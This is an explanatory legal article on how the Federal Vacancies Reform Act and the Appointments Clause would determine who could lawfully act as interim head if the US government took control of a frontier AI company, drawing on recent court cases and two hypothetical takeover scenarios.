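# Acting officials and the Federal Vacancies Reform Act in a US government takeover of an AI company

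## Acting officials and why a takeover of an AI company would need them

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 (the Vacancies Act, or FVRA) is the general United States law on who may temporarily do the job of a senior federal official when the post is empty. It applies to Senate-confirmed offices, which the President fills by nomination and a Senate vote. The person who steps in, called an acting official, exercises the powers of the office without being appointed to it.

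The Act would matter a great deal if the federal government took over a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. A takeover is any step that gives the government operating control of such a company, whether by seizure, purchase, statute or conservatorship (in which an agency runs a company that others still own). A federal office would then have the power to run the company. That office could well be vacant on the first day, and the Senate can take months to confirm someone to fill it.

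### The Appointments Clause

A vacancy is a legal problem because the Appointments Clause in Article II of the Constitution limits how "Officers of the United States", the officials who wield significant federal authority, can be appointed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026) explains that the clause divides these officers into two ranks. Principal officers, such as department heads, can take office only after the President nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Inferior officers are appointed the same way by default, but Congress may pass a law letting the President alone, a department head or a court appoint them.

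Congress often leaves the default in place, so many inferior officers also need Senate confirmation. The Vacancies Act covers Senate-confirmed officers of both ranks, principal and inferior. The distinction still matters because the constitutional objections to acting service are most serious when the vacant office is principal.

In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court called the Appointments Clause "among the significant structural safeguards of the constitutional scheme". The clause lets the Senate reject the President's choice for an office. An acting official gets the powers of the office before the Senate has had a chance to reject that person for that job. The Constitution itself provides one way to avoid the delay. The President can make a recess appointment, which fills a vacancy while the Senate is away and expires at the end of the Senate's next session.

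Governments use acting officials so that someone can sign orders while an office is vacant. Officers resign or die without warning, a new President has many senior posts to fill at once, and confirmation is slow. Courts have usually held that an acting officer who serves under a statute has all the authority of the office. The acting head of a nationalised AI company could therefore halt a training run or release a model with the same authority as a confirmed head. There are narrow exceptions. In 2020, for example, a federal district court held that an acting Secretary of Homeland Security could not use the Secretary's power to change the department's order of succession.

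Acting authority normally comes from a statute. An agency may also delegate the duties of a vacant office to another official, who does not take the acting title. Presidents have at times claimed an inherent constitutional power to name acting officers without a statute. The Justice Department asserted that power in March 2025 to install acting board members at two small foreign-aid bodies, the Inter-American Foundation and the United States African Development Foundation. According to the Congressional Research Service, every court that had ruled on the merits by April 2026 had rejected the claim, though appeals were continuing. If the claim succeeded, a President could ignore most of the limits Congress has set on acting officials.

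### How Congress came to limit temporary service

Those limits are nearly as old as the government. A 1792 law let the President choose stand-ins for vacant posts in the departments of State, Treasury and War, and set no limit on how long they could serve. Congress added a six-month limit in 1795. The first statute called the Vacancies Act, passed in 1868, allowed only the first assistant, meaning the top deputy to the vacant office, or someone the President chose from among officials the Senate had already confirmed to other posts. They could serve for only ten days, which Congress raised to thirty in 1891.

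For about a century, the executive branch interpreted this law strictly, limiting its own power to fill vacancies temporarily. *The New Vacancies Act* (Rosenberg 1998), a report written for Congress, describes Justice Department opinions from 1880 to 1977 that took this view. Under those opinions, each vacancy allowed only one period of temporary service, so a President could not follow the first assistant's thirty days with another thirty under a second stand-in. The period kept running even if the President sent a nominee to the Senate, and once it ended, nobody could lawfully use the powers of the office.

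By 1973 the Justice Department had found a way around the Vacancies Act's time limit. The department's founding statute vests the functions of nearly everyone in the department in the Attorney General, and lets the Attorney General authorise any other officer or employee to perform them. The department reasoned that the powers of a missing Assistant Attorney General therefore already belonged to the Attorney General, who could delegate them to anyone in the department for any length of time. On this view the Vacancies Act was only one of several ways to cover a vacancy. But every executive department has a similar provision, so if the argument was valid, any of them could ignore the time limit.

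The Comptroller General, who audits the executive branch for Congress, consistently rejected the argument. Rosenberg rejected it too, partly on historical grounds. The delegation provision dates from 1870, when Congress was bringing the government's scattered lawyers under one chief, and the debates that year did not discuss vacancies. The same statute named the Solicitor General to act for an absent Attorney General, so Congress evidently still thought vacancies needed their own rules. Rosenberg was writing for one side of a dispute between the branches, but the point about the text is a good one.

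Congress tried to settle the matter in 1988. It extended the limit from 30 days to 120, suspended the limit while a nomination was pending, and applied the Act to all executive agencies. The Senate committee wrote in its report that the Act was now the only way someone could serve temporarily in a vacant office. Justice Department lawyers disagreed in 1989, arguing that a committee could not change a statute's meaning by describing it differently afterwards.

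On 28 February 1998, acting officials held 64 of the 320 Senate-confirmed posts in the 14 executive departments, and 43 of them had passed the 120-day limit. One acting official at the Commerce Department had served for three years, and the Justice Department's Criminal Division had gone more than 30 months under an acting head before the President nominated anyone.

The Attorney General finally provoked Congress in December 1997 by making Bill Lann Lee acting head of the Civil Rights Division, in apparent breach of the Act. Congress held hearings, and in March 1998 a federal appeals court read the old Act narrowly, which alarmed senators further. A reform bill reached the Senate floor that September but failed to get the votes needed to end debate. Its sponsors then negotiated a compromise with the administration and put it into a large spending bill, which became law on 21 October 1998.

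In the new Vacancies Act, Congress rejected the Justice Department's position. The Act is the exclusive means of authorising acting service in a Senate-confirmed office unless another statute expressly provides for it, and a general power to delegate does not count as an express provision. It lets acting officials serve longer than before, ordinarily for 210 days. Unlike the earlier laws, it also denies legal force to certain acts of a person who serves unlawfully, and the agency cannot ratify those acts later. Courts still disagree about how much of a vacant office's work an agency may delegate, although Senator Robert Byrd had told colleagues that the bill would "once and for all" end the arguments for treating the Act as optional.

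### Where takeover proposals stand in late 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the federal government has not taken over any frontier AI developer. It has threatened to compel one, and politicians of both parties have talked about the government owning part of several.

The threat came in February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for surveillance of American citizens and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic said in a public statement that the department had threatened to drop the company from its systems, label it a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. People familiar with the talks gave the German broadcaster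 DW much the same account of the last two threats and attributed them to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* cited a person familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the President was considering an order under the Defense Production Act as an alternative to blacklisting the company.

The Defense Production Act is a Cold War statute that gives the President powers over domestic industry in the name of national defense. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) says the law has become a general-purpose tool for presidential intervention in the economy, used by both parties.

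The Pentagon chose the blacklist. Amodei (2026) confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic had received the designation by letter on 4 March and would challenge it in court. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the challenge failed on appeal in September. Even the threatened order would not have been a takeover, because a company ordered to strip safeguards from a product still has its own chief executive, and no federal office has to run it.

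Public ownership of AI companies has been discussed more widely. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock that would go into a new sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). A congressional report warned that the measure could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a much smaller share of 5% from each leading company, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

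President Trump has spoken warmly of a public stake in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quoted him in June calling a public partnership in the industry "a beautiful thing". In an interview on 28 September, he ruled out nationalising the frontier labs but said "I might" to taking shares in them, as the government had done with the chipmaker Intel. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported the exchange and noted that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in that company. A 5% holding would not give the government operating control, but half the stock might, depending on the votes attached to it.

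Outright nationalisation has advocates outside government. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) reports that the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in August that Washington should consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if the market judged them financially unviable. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for nationalisation without that condition, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not hold. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such calls and argues that they recur with every major technology.

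Washington has pursued supervision of AI companies that stay private. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord. The Vice President presented them as working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Two weeks later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) described the administration's still unpublished framework for AI models as a licensing system in all but name. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 30 November, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued that the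 security of the labs is a national responsibility and not a private business decision.

One of the regulatory proposals would raise the vacancy problem immediately. A bill Sanders unveiled in September would ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The head of a new department is a principal officer, and nobody would hold the job on the day the law took effect.

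### Two examples

A takeover could place a company under an existing office or one that Congress creates for the purpose. The law treats the two cases differently, as an invented example of each illustrates. Both examples assume that the takeover is lawful, which is a separate and difficult question.

**Example A.** On 1 March 2027 the President signs an executive order that gives control of a frontier AI developer to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology. This existing Senate-confirmed official also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency. The Under Secretary resigns the same day, which leaves the office vacant. The office still has its staff and its place under the Secretary of Commerce.

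**Example B.** On 1 March 2027, a statute takes effect that moves a frontier AI developer into a new agency, the Frontier AI Administration. The President must nominate an Administrator to lead it, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. No one has held this office before, so no one has resigned from it, and there is no deputy to serve as acting Administrator.

Anyone who has to put interim leadership in place on 1 March, or to judge afterwards whether somebody did so lawfully, needs to work through these questions in order:

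1. Which office holds the legal power to run the company, and does the Vacancies Act cover a vacancy in it? In Example B the doubt is whether an office that has always been empty counts as vacant.
2. If the Act applies, who is eligible to serve as acting head?
3. When does that person's time run out, and what does a nomination do to the clock?
4. Does some other statute name the acting head, in addition to the Vacancies Act or in place of it?
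5. Could an official run the company by delegation, with no acting head at all?
6. Does the Constitution forbid an arrangement that the statutes allow, particularly one that goes on for a long time?
7. If the person in charge was serving unlawfully, which of their decisions are void, and who can ask a court to say so?

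## Which office would run the company, and whether the Vacancies Act covers it

Whether the Vacancies Act applies depends on who receives the power to run the company. The government could give that power to a confirmed secretary, to an existing office that is vacant, to an office Congress has just created, or to a manager whose job doesn't require Senate confirmation.

| Who receives the power | Is a Senate-confirmed office vacant? | Does the Vacancies Act apply? |
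|---|---|---|
| A confirmed secretary, in person | No | Not until the secretary leaves |
| The Under Secretary of Commerce, who has just resigned (Example A) | Yes | Yes |
| The Administrator of a new agency (Example B) | Doubtful, because no one has held the office | Unsettled |
| A manager whose post needs no Senate confirmation | No | No, but the Appointments Clause might block the appointment |

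The Act does not apply while a confirmed secretary runs the company, even if the secretary delegates the daily work to a subordinate. If the secretary resigned, the Act would apply to that vacancy as it does to others.

The President might prefer to install a manager, such as a government trustee or a new chief executive, in a post that has never required Senate confirmation. The Act does not cover such posts. But a manager with significant federal authority is an officer under the Appointments Clause, whatever the job title, so the President would at least need a law that allows the appointment without Senate confirmation. That law may not be enough if the manager reports only to the President. In *Aviel v. Gor* (2025), two judges on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated directors with no superior but the President as principal officers, who need Senate confirmation.

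### Executive agencies and government corporations

The Act covers Senate-confirmed offices in an "Executive agency", which for the Act's purposes includes the Executive Office of the President. 5 U.S.C. 105 defines an Executive agency as an executive department, a government corporation or an independent establishment. Section 103 defines a government corporation as one "owned or controlled by the Government of the United States". An independent establishment is anything in the executive branch that does not belong to a department or a government corporation, with exceptions for the postal bodies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told agencies in its *Guidance on Application of Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998* (1999) that the definition covers almost the whole executive branch.

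Both examples pass this test. In Example A, the Under Secretary's office belongs to the Commerce Department, an executive department. In Example B, the Frontier AI Administration would be an independent establishment if it stood alone, or part of a department if Congress put it inside one.

A seized AI developer could count as a government corporation even while private investors still owned its shares, because a takeover gives the government operating control. But the Vacancies Act would cover its chief executive only if the job were also one that the President fills with the Senate's consent, and only Congress can impose that requirement.

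Congress can also keep a corporation outside the definition. In *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump* (2025), a federal district court considered the body that distributes federal money to public radio and television stations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court held that the Vacancies Act did not apply because federal statutes made clear that the corporation was not an agency, regardless of whether the Constitution would treat it as private or governmental. A takeover statute that declared the nationalised developer "not an agency of the United States" could therefore put its leadership beyond the Act, perhaps unintentionally.

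The D.C. Circuit's *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025) depended on the same definition. In May 2025 the President fired the Librarian of Congress and used the Vacancies Act to name Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, as acting Librarian. Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library, had just released a report on the use of copyrighted works to train AI models, and the White House told her by email the next day that she was dismissed. Only the Librarian can dismiss the head of the Copyright Office, so the government needed Blanche to be a lawful acting Librarian.

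In September 2025 the court voted two to one to let Perlmutter stay while her case continued. Judge Florence Pan, writing for the majority, considered each of the three parts of the definition. The Library is not on the statutory list of departments, and it is not a corporation. It is also unlikely to be an independent establishment, because Congress created it as part of the legislative branch. Pan also listed more than a dozen provisions of Title 5, the part of the US Code that contains the Act, in which Congress named the Library separately from executive agencies. Perlmutter later made a similar argument to the Supreme Court, SCOTUSblog reported, saying that the question was how Congress had organised the Library, not whether its officials perform some executive functions.

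The Supreme Court left her in place on 30 June 2026, in a two-sentence order that it described as "not a ruling on the merits", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The administration has since urged the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her during the appeal, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. The majority's reading is therefore provisional, but the text it relies on would be hard to read differently.

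The Congressional Research Service infers that the Act might not cover military officers, because elsewhere in Title 5 Congress defined an "officer" partly as someone appointed in the civil service, which excludes people in uniform. Generals and admirals also need Senate confirmation, so the question would matter if the President put the company under a military command. A civilian office would avoid the problem, even in a military department. The Office of Legal Counsel noted in 1999 that, according to the Senate committee's report, the Act covers the Army, Navy and Air Force departments because they are part of the Department of Defense, so a vacancy in the office of Secretary of the Army would qualify.

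### If a board runs the company

A government corporation often has a board of directors. Under 5 U.S.C. 3349c, the Act does not cover any Senate-confirmed member of a board or commission that "governs an independent establishment or Government corporation". It also does not cover members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Surface Transportation Board, or the judges of certain specialised courts.

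If the takeover statute turned the developer into a government corporation under seven Senate-confirmed directors, the corporation would be an Executive agency, but the Act would not let the President name any acting directors. No deputy would automatically fill a vacant seat, and the Act's 210-day limit on acting service would not apply. Until the Senate confirmed a quorum of directors, the President would need a recess appointment or a provision in the corporation's own statute to fill seats.

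Many boards have a holdover rule, which lets directors stay after their terms end until they are replaced. The rule would not help a new corporation, which has no directors to hold over. The Inter-American Foundation and the United States African Development Foundation both have a holdover rule, but it did not help them in February 2025 because the President had fired their directors.

An organisation can run for a while without a board, as when a management committee of senior staff ran the African Development Foundation for part of 2025. A developer's existing executives could keep its models running and its employees paid. But they could not make the decisions that the statute reserved to the board, which at both foundations included choosing the chief executive. A board is therefore a risky choice for a takeover that needs someone in charge on the first day.

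The exclusion has limits that a drafter could use. By its terms, it applies only to boards that govern an independent establishment or a government corporation, so it would seem not to cover a board running a bureau inside the Commerce Department. It may also not apply to someone who sits on a board only because of another office. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 district court decision on the Export-Import Bank, whose president and first vice president serve on the board because they hold those separate offices. If Congress gave the nationalised developer a Senate-confirmed chief executive who also had a board seat, the Act might well cover a vacancy in the chief executive's office.

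### Whether a firing creates a vacancy

Even if the Act covers a type of office, a particular office of that type may not be vacant in the sense the Act requires. Section 3345 applies when a Senate-confirmed officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the duties of the office. Example A clearly meets this condition because the Under Secretary resigns.

A President who wanted the company in more cooperative hands might instead fire the Under Secretary. The Act can be read to exclude firings. Death and resignation happen without any act of the President, and "unable" often suggests illness or incapacity. A fired officer is still able to do the job, but the President will not allow it. One can also argue from the Act's purpose that firings should not count, because otherwise a President could replace an official the Senate confirmed with one it never considered for that post.

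The case for covering firings is stronger. A fired officer can no longer lawfully perform the duties of the office, which is an inability in the plain sense of the word. Section 3345 also counts the end of a fixed term as an inability to serve. An officer whose term has expired may be perfectly healthy, so Congress evidently meant the word to include loss of the office as well as incapacity. The Office of Legal Counsel added that Senators Fred Thompson and Robert Byrd gave firing as an example during the 1998 floor debate, along with imprisonment and sickness.

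Some doubt remains about whether the Vacancies Act applies after a firing. The Congressional Research Service traces it to a 2018 district court case in Texas, *United States v. Valencia*, and to a 2019 article by Ben Miller-Gootnick in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*. It also cites the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell, who found that the text, legislative history and policy considerations all favoured applying the Act in that case. The executive branch acts on that view. In its Supreme Court application in *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (2025), the government described the President as removing the Librarian of Congress and then designating an acting one under the Act. The D.C. Circuit rejected that designation because of the kind of body the Library is, not because of the firing.

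An administration that fired the Under Secretary in Example A could therefore expect to use the Act, with a modest risk of losing in court. The question will probably come up more often because *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) lets Presidents fire members of agency boards without cause, which makes vacancies easier to create.

### Whether an office that no one has held can be vacant

In Example B nobody has died, resigned or become unable to do the job, because there has never been an Administrator. Read literally, section 3345 therefore does not authorise anyone to act in the office. Several other rules in the Act also seem written for an office that someone has left. The time limit runs from the date the vacancy occurs. A senior employee qualifies to act only after working in the agency for at least 90 days during the year before the vacancy, which nobody could have done on the agency's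 first day.

The best argument that the Act covers a new office comes from its exclusivity rule, section 3347, which applies to "any office of an Executive agency" that requires Senate confirmation and does not mention a departing officer. It would be strange for Congress to regulate acting service closely in old offices and ignore it in new ones. A court persuaded by this might say that nobody is able to perform the duties of an empty office. That reading fits the wording poorly, however, because the Act refers to an officer who is "unable" to perform the duties, and Example B has no officer.

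The mismatch between the two sections could leave the government worse off than it would be without the Act. If section 3347 covers new offices and section 3345 does not, the Act bars acting service in a new office without authorising anyone to serve, and the Frontier AI Administration can have no acting head unless another statute provides for one. If neither section covers new offices, the Act does not prevent the President from naming an acting head, but the President still needs some other legal authority to do so.

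The Office of Legal Counsel did not address new offices in its 1999 guidance, which describes a vacancy as arising when "a relevant officer" dies, resigns or becomes unable to serve. The recent litigation does not help either, because the disputes over the Library of Congress, the two foundations and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting all concerned posts that people had already held. The question is unsettled, but the literal reading is stronger. A President who relied on the Act alone in Example B would give opponents of the new agency an argument that its first head had no authority. Congress could remove the doubt with a transitional clause in the takeover statute.

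### The President's claim to name acting officials without a statute

If the Act provides no acting head, a President may still claim the power to name one. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended that claim in its opinion *Temporary Presidential Designation of Acting Board Members of the Inter-American Foundation* (14 March 2025).

The opinion grew out of the President's effort to shrink the Inter-American Foundation and the African Development Foundation to the minimum the law required. He fired their directors on 24 and 26 February. On 28 February, after informal advice from the same office, he named Pete Marocco, a State Department official, as acting member and chair of both boards.

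The office's argument starts from the President's duty under Article II to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". If an agency has no leaders, the President has nobody to direct or dismiss and so cannot ensure that it carries out the law. The office concluded that the duty implies a power to designate temporary leaders when a vacancy would seriously impede the agency's work, at least where no statute forbids it. It thought no statute did so here, because the foundations' own laws do not mention acting directors and the exclusion for boards makes the whole Vacancies Act inapplicable, including the rule that makes the Act exclusive. The office could cite its own opinions from 1977, 1994 and 2001, and it limited its advice to these two agencies.

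The reasoning is harder to limit, since a board might lack leaders because the Senate is slow or because the President has just fired them all. Lawfare's analysis of the lawsuits that followed raised the prospect of a President creating vacancies on a board and then filling them without permission from Congress.

Sara Aviel, the Inter-American Foundation's chief executive, sued after both the President and Marocco purported to dismiss her. A district judge ordered the government to keep treating her as chief executive, and in June 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that order. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Cornelia Pillard, wrote that recess appointments are the Constitution's only express exception to Senate confirmation for principal officers. He thought the President's general duty to execute the laws was unlikely to contain a second, much larger exception. Judge Neomi Rao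 dissented because she thought the President could fire Aviel directly, but she agreed that Marocco's appointment was probably invalid.

Aviel won a final judgment in August 2025. The government dropped its appeal on 2 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aviel v. Gor*, so the appeals court never gave a full ruling.

The fight over the African Development Foundation lasted longer. Rural Development Innovations, a Zambian consulting firm that got all its funding from the foundation, sued after Marocco cancelled its grant. Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia first blocked Marocco from acting as chair, then narrowed the order to protect only the firm's grant. Marocco took control again and cut the other employees off from the foundation's offices and computer systems, which left the firm with nobody else to deal with. On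 13 March 2026, in *Rural Development Innovations Limited v. Marocco*, Leon ruled that the appointment violated the Appointments Clause and had no basis in the Vacancies Act or the foundation's own statute. He barred Marocco from serving as a director or president of the foundation. The firm lost its separate claims that Marocco had unlawfully dismantled the agency, so a court may reject the manager and still decline to review the policy.

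Leon also held that the Act's penalty provision, section 3348, deprived Marocco's decisions of legal force. This is the weakest part of the ruling. Section 3349c provides that sections 3345 to 3349b "shall not apply" to members of such boards, and section 3348 falls within that range. Like the judge in Aviel's case, Leon relied on a cross-reference to section 3349c in the penalty provision. The Office of Legal Counsel had considered the same cross-reference a year earlier and read it as merely marking where the Act stops applying. That seems the more natural reading. Adopting it would not have saved Marocco's decisions, because Leon also held that they were void under the Constitution.

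The government made the same constitutional argument in the Library of Congress case, and the D.C. Circuit majority rejected it in a footnote. Five appeals judges have doubted the argument, including Katsas and Rao, whom President Trump appointed. Their statements carry less weight than final rulings would, because they came in emergency rulings about who was likely to win. The two final judgments against Marocco are from trial courts, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

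A takeover of an AI company could also revive an argument that the government did not use for the foundations. Katsas noted that in *Williams v. Phillips* (1973) the D.C. Circuit had suggested that the President might have an inherent power to fill a vacant office temporarily to deal with an emergency. A leadership gap at a small grant-making agency could not plausibly be called an emergency, but the government would have a much better case if it had just seized a frontier developer on national security grounds. However, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the court also said that such a power, if it existed, would not justify keeping an acting director for four and a half months without sending the Senate a nominee.

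The argument would be weak in Example A, because the Vacancies Act already offers a lawful way to name an acting head and the Justice Department claims the power only where no statute rules it out. It would be more useful in Example B, or for a corporation with an empty board. Even there, the government would do best to present the appointment as lasting only weeks and to nominate a permanent head at once. In Example B, the government would also have to explain why section 3347 does not forbid the appointment.

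## Who may serve as acting head

Where the Vacancies Act applies, as it does in Example A, section 3345(a) allows three kinds of people to act. The first assistant, or top deputy, takes over by default. The President may instead choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed to a different post, or a senior employee of the same agency. Only the President may override the default, so in Example A the Secretary of Commerce could not do so, even though the Secretary supervises the Under Secretary.

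### The deputy who takes over by default

In Example A, the Under Secretary's first assistant automatically becomes acting Under Secretary when the resignation takes effect. The first assistant then controls the AI developer, but may well be a career scientist who took the job to manage measurement laboratories.

The Act does not define "first assistant", so it is not always clear who holds the position. Judge Eric Miller of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained in *USA v. Jackson* (2026) that Congress has named a first assistant by statute for a few offices. The Deputy Attorney General, for example, is first assistant to the Attorney General. Agencies have named many others by regulation. For some offices the only record is an internal order or a departmental manual, which officials can rewrite quickly.

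In February 2001 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which monitors compliance with the Act for Congress, advised that acting officers should have to produce dated documents proving that they became first assistant before the vacancy. GAO dropped that position later the same year, but three appeals courts have since ruled that the person must have been first assistant before the vacancy. A government preparing for Example A should have the dated document in its files by 28 February.

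### The officials a President may choose instead

A President who doubts that the deputy can run an AI company may instead choose anyone now serving in another Senate-confirmed office. There are about 1,200 such offices, according to the Justice Department's request for Supreme Court review of the *Jackson* decision, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sauer, Duva and colleagues, 2026). The Deputy Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of Energy or an ambassador would qualify. The Act does not require the official to know anything about the agency's work. The official can also keep the old job, and so might have only a few hours a week for the company.

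The Senate's first draft of the Act, in 1998, allowed only first assistants and Senate-confirmed officials to serve in an acting role. Senator Joseph Lieberman objected that people in confirmed posts "already have a lot to do", and Senator Carl Levin warned that a new administration might find the deputy positions empty. Congress therefore added senior agency employees. They must have worked in the agency for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy, in a position that paid at least the minimum rate for GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale.

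In Example A, the agency is the whole Commerce Department, because the Act's definition of an executive agency refers to departments, not their bureaus. The President could choose a laboratory head at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or a senior manager from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. A senior official from the Census Bureau would also be eligible. For a vacancy on 1 March 2027, the employee must have started work by 1 December 2026 to have served 90 days.

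Presidents rely heavily on these two options when they take office. Sauer and colleagues count 31 designations of confirmed officials and senior employees on 20 January 2025.

### Outsiders and company executives

The developer's chief executive probably knows the most about running it, but fits none of the three groups on takeover day because he or she is not the Under Secretary's deputy, holds no Senate-confirmed office and has never worked for the Commerce Department. An investor, a retired general or a professor of computer science would be ineligible for the same reasons. A former Cabinet secretary would also be ineligible, because the Act requires a confirmed official to be currently in office.

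Waiting for the chief executive to complete 90 days of service does not help, because days served after the vacancy arose do not count towards it. If the department hired the executive on 1 March, the 90 days would be complete at the end of May, but they would count only towards a later vacancy, for example if the Senate confirmed a new Under Secretary who then left.

A government that plans ahead could hire the executive into a senior Commerce job at least 90 days before the Under Secretary leaves. It could also make the executive first assistant shortly before the resignation, since the Act sets no minimum service for a first assistant who takes over automatically. Sauer and colleagues point out that an agency could do this "one minute before" the officer departs. They meant it as a criticism of the appeals courts' rule, which constrains a government after a sudden death but hardly does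 so when the government arranges the resignation. The criticism is fair, but a court might still question whether someone who held the post for a minute had actually served as first assistant.

### Why the nominee usually cannot be the acting head

Under section 3345(b)(1) of the Vacancies Act, the President's nominee for an office usually "may not serve as an acting officer for an office under this section" while the Senate deliberates. This bar does not apply to a nominee who was first assistant for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy.

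The provision begins "Notwithstanding subsection (a)(1)", which refers to the rule that first assistants take over by default. For almost two decades, the executive branch read those words to mean that the ban covered only first assistants, and that a confirmed official or senior employee could therefore be nominee and acting head at the same time.

The Supreme Court rejected the executive branch's reading in *NLRB v. SW General* (2017). The case concerned Lafe Solomon, a career lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that polices relations between employers and unions. The Board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, left in June 2010, and President Obama directed Solomon, who qualified as a senior employee, to act in the post. In January 2011, Obama nominated Solomon for the permanent job. The Senate never confirmed him, and he remained acting general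 counsel until November 2013.

In January 2013 one of the Board's regional directors, acting under Solomon's authority, issued a complaint against SW General, an ambulance company, for failing to pay bonuses to long-serving employees. The company argued that Solomon had lost the right to act as soon as the President nominated him. The company won in the Supreme Court by six votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Labor Relations Board v. SW General, Inc*.

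Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the main clause of the ban, which applies to any "person" who acts "under this section". The section covers all three kinds of acting official. Congress could have written "first assistant" if it had meant only first assistants.

Roberts then explained that "notwithstanding," in the ban's opening words, settles which rule prevails when two conflict. Congress had a reason to mention the rule for first assistants, because their succession is automatic and mandatory and so conflicts most sharply with the ban. Mentioning that rule did not exempt everyone else from the ban. Roberts gave the example of a radio station that promises hits from the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and adds that, notwithstanding its promise of 1960s hits, it plays no British bands. No listener would expect to hear British bands from the 1970s.

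Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought the opening words limited the ban to first assistants. Her dissent also relied on practice since 1998. The Justice Department and GAO had both told agencies that the ban covered only first assistants, and Presidents of both parties had acted on that advice. The government counted 112 nominations over 19 years that fit its reading. The Senate had considered such nominees without complaining that they were serving illegally.

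The majority drew much less from the Senate's silence. Senators might not have noticed the problem, or might not have wanted to reject a good candidate over it. (Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority and wrote separately about the Constitution.)

Besides the 90-day exception, the Act exempts a first assistant whom the Senate has confirmed to that position, regardless of how long they have served in it. This exemption does not apply in Example A because the Under Secretary's deputy does not need Senate confirmation.

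A President therefore usually cannot have the same person as both nominee and acting head. Suppose the President directs the Deputy Secretary of Commerce to run the AI developer from 1 March, then nominates the same person as Under Secretary on 10 April. The Deputy Secretary must stop serving as acting head that day, and the company gets its second interim head in six weeks. The President could keep the Deputy Secretary in charge by nominating somebody else.

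For Example A, the rules on eligibility and nomination combine as follows.

| Candidate | Can this person act? | Can this person be the nominee while acting? |
|---|---|---|
| A deputy who has been first assistant since 1 December 2026 or earlier | Yes, automatically | Yes |
| A deputy who became first assistant in February 2027 | Yes, automatically | No |
| The Deputy Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if the President so directs | No |
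| A senior Commerce employee with 90 days' service | Yes, if the President so directs | No |
| The developer's chief executive | No | No, but the President may nominate the executive and have someone else act |
| An outsider who becomes first assistant after 1 March | No, according to three appeals courts | No |

If the President wants an outsider, such as the developer's chief executive, as the permanent head, the ban means that person has to wait for Senate confirmation while someone else signs the orders.

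### First assistants named after the vacancy

The limits on whom a President may choose would matter much less if an agency could appoint a first assistant after the office became vacant and that person automatically became its acting head. The Secretary of Commerce could then appoint the developer's chief executive as principal deputy on 2 March, and the executive would become acting Under Secretary the same day. The Justice Department says this is lawful, but most judges who have recently considered the question disagree.

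An earlier version of the dispute arose at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which screens asylum seekers. The agency's director resigned on 1 June 2019, and the deputy director automatically became acting director. Nine days later the acting Secretary of Homeland Security gave the new job of principal deputy director to Ken Cuccinelli, a former attorney general of Virginia who had not worked at the agency, and changed the order of succession so that the job counted as first assistant. The job would end once the Senate confirmed a director. In July the agency, under Cuccinelli, cut asylum seekers' time to prepare for their first screening interview, and several of them sued.

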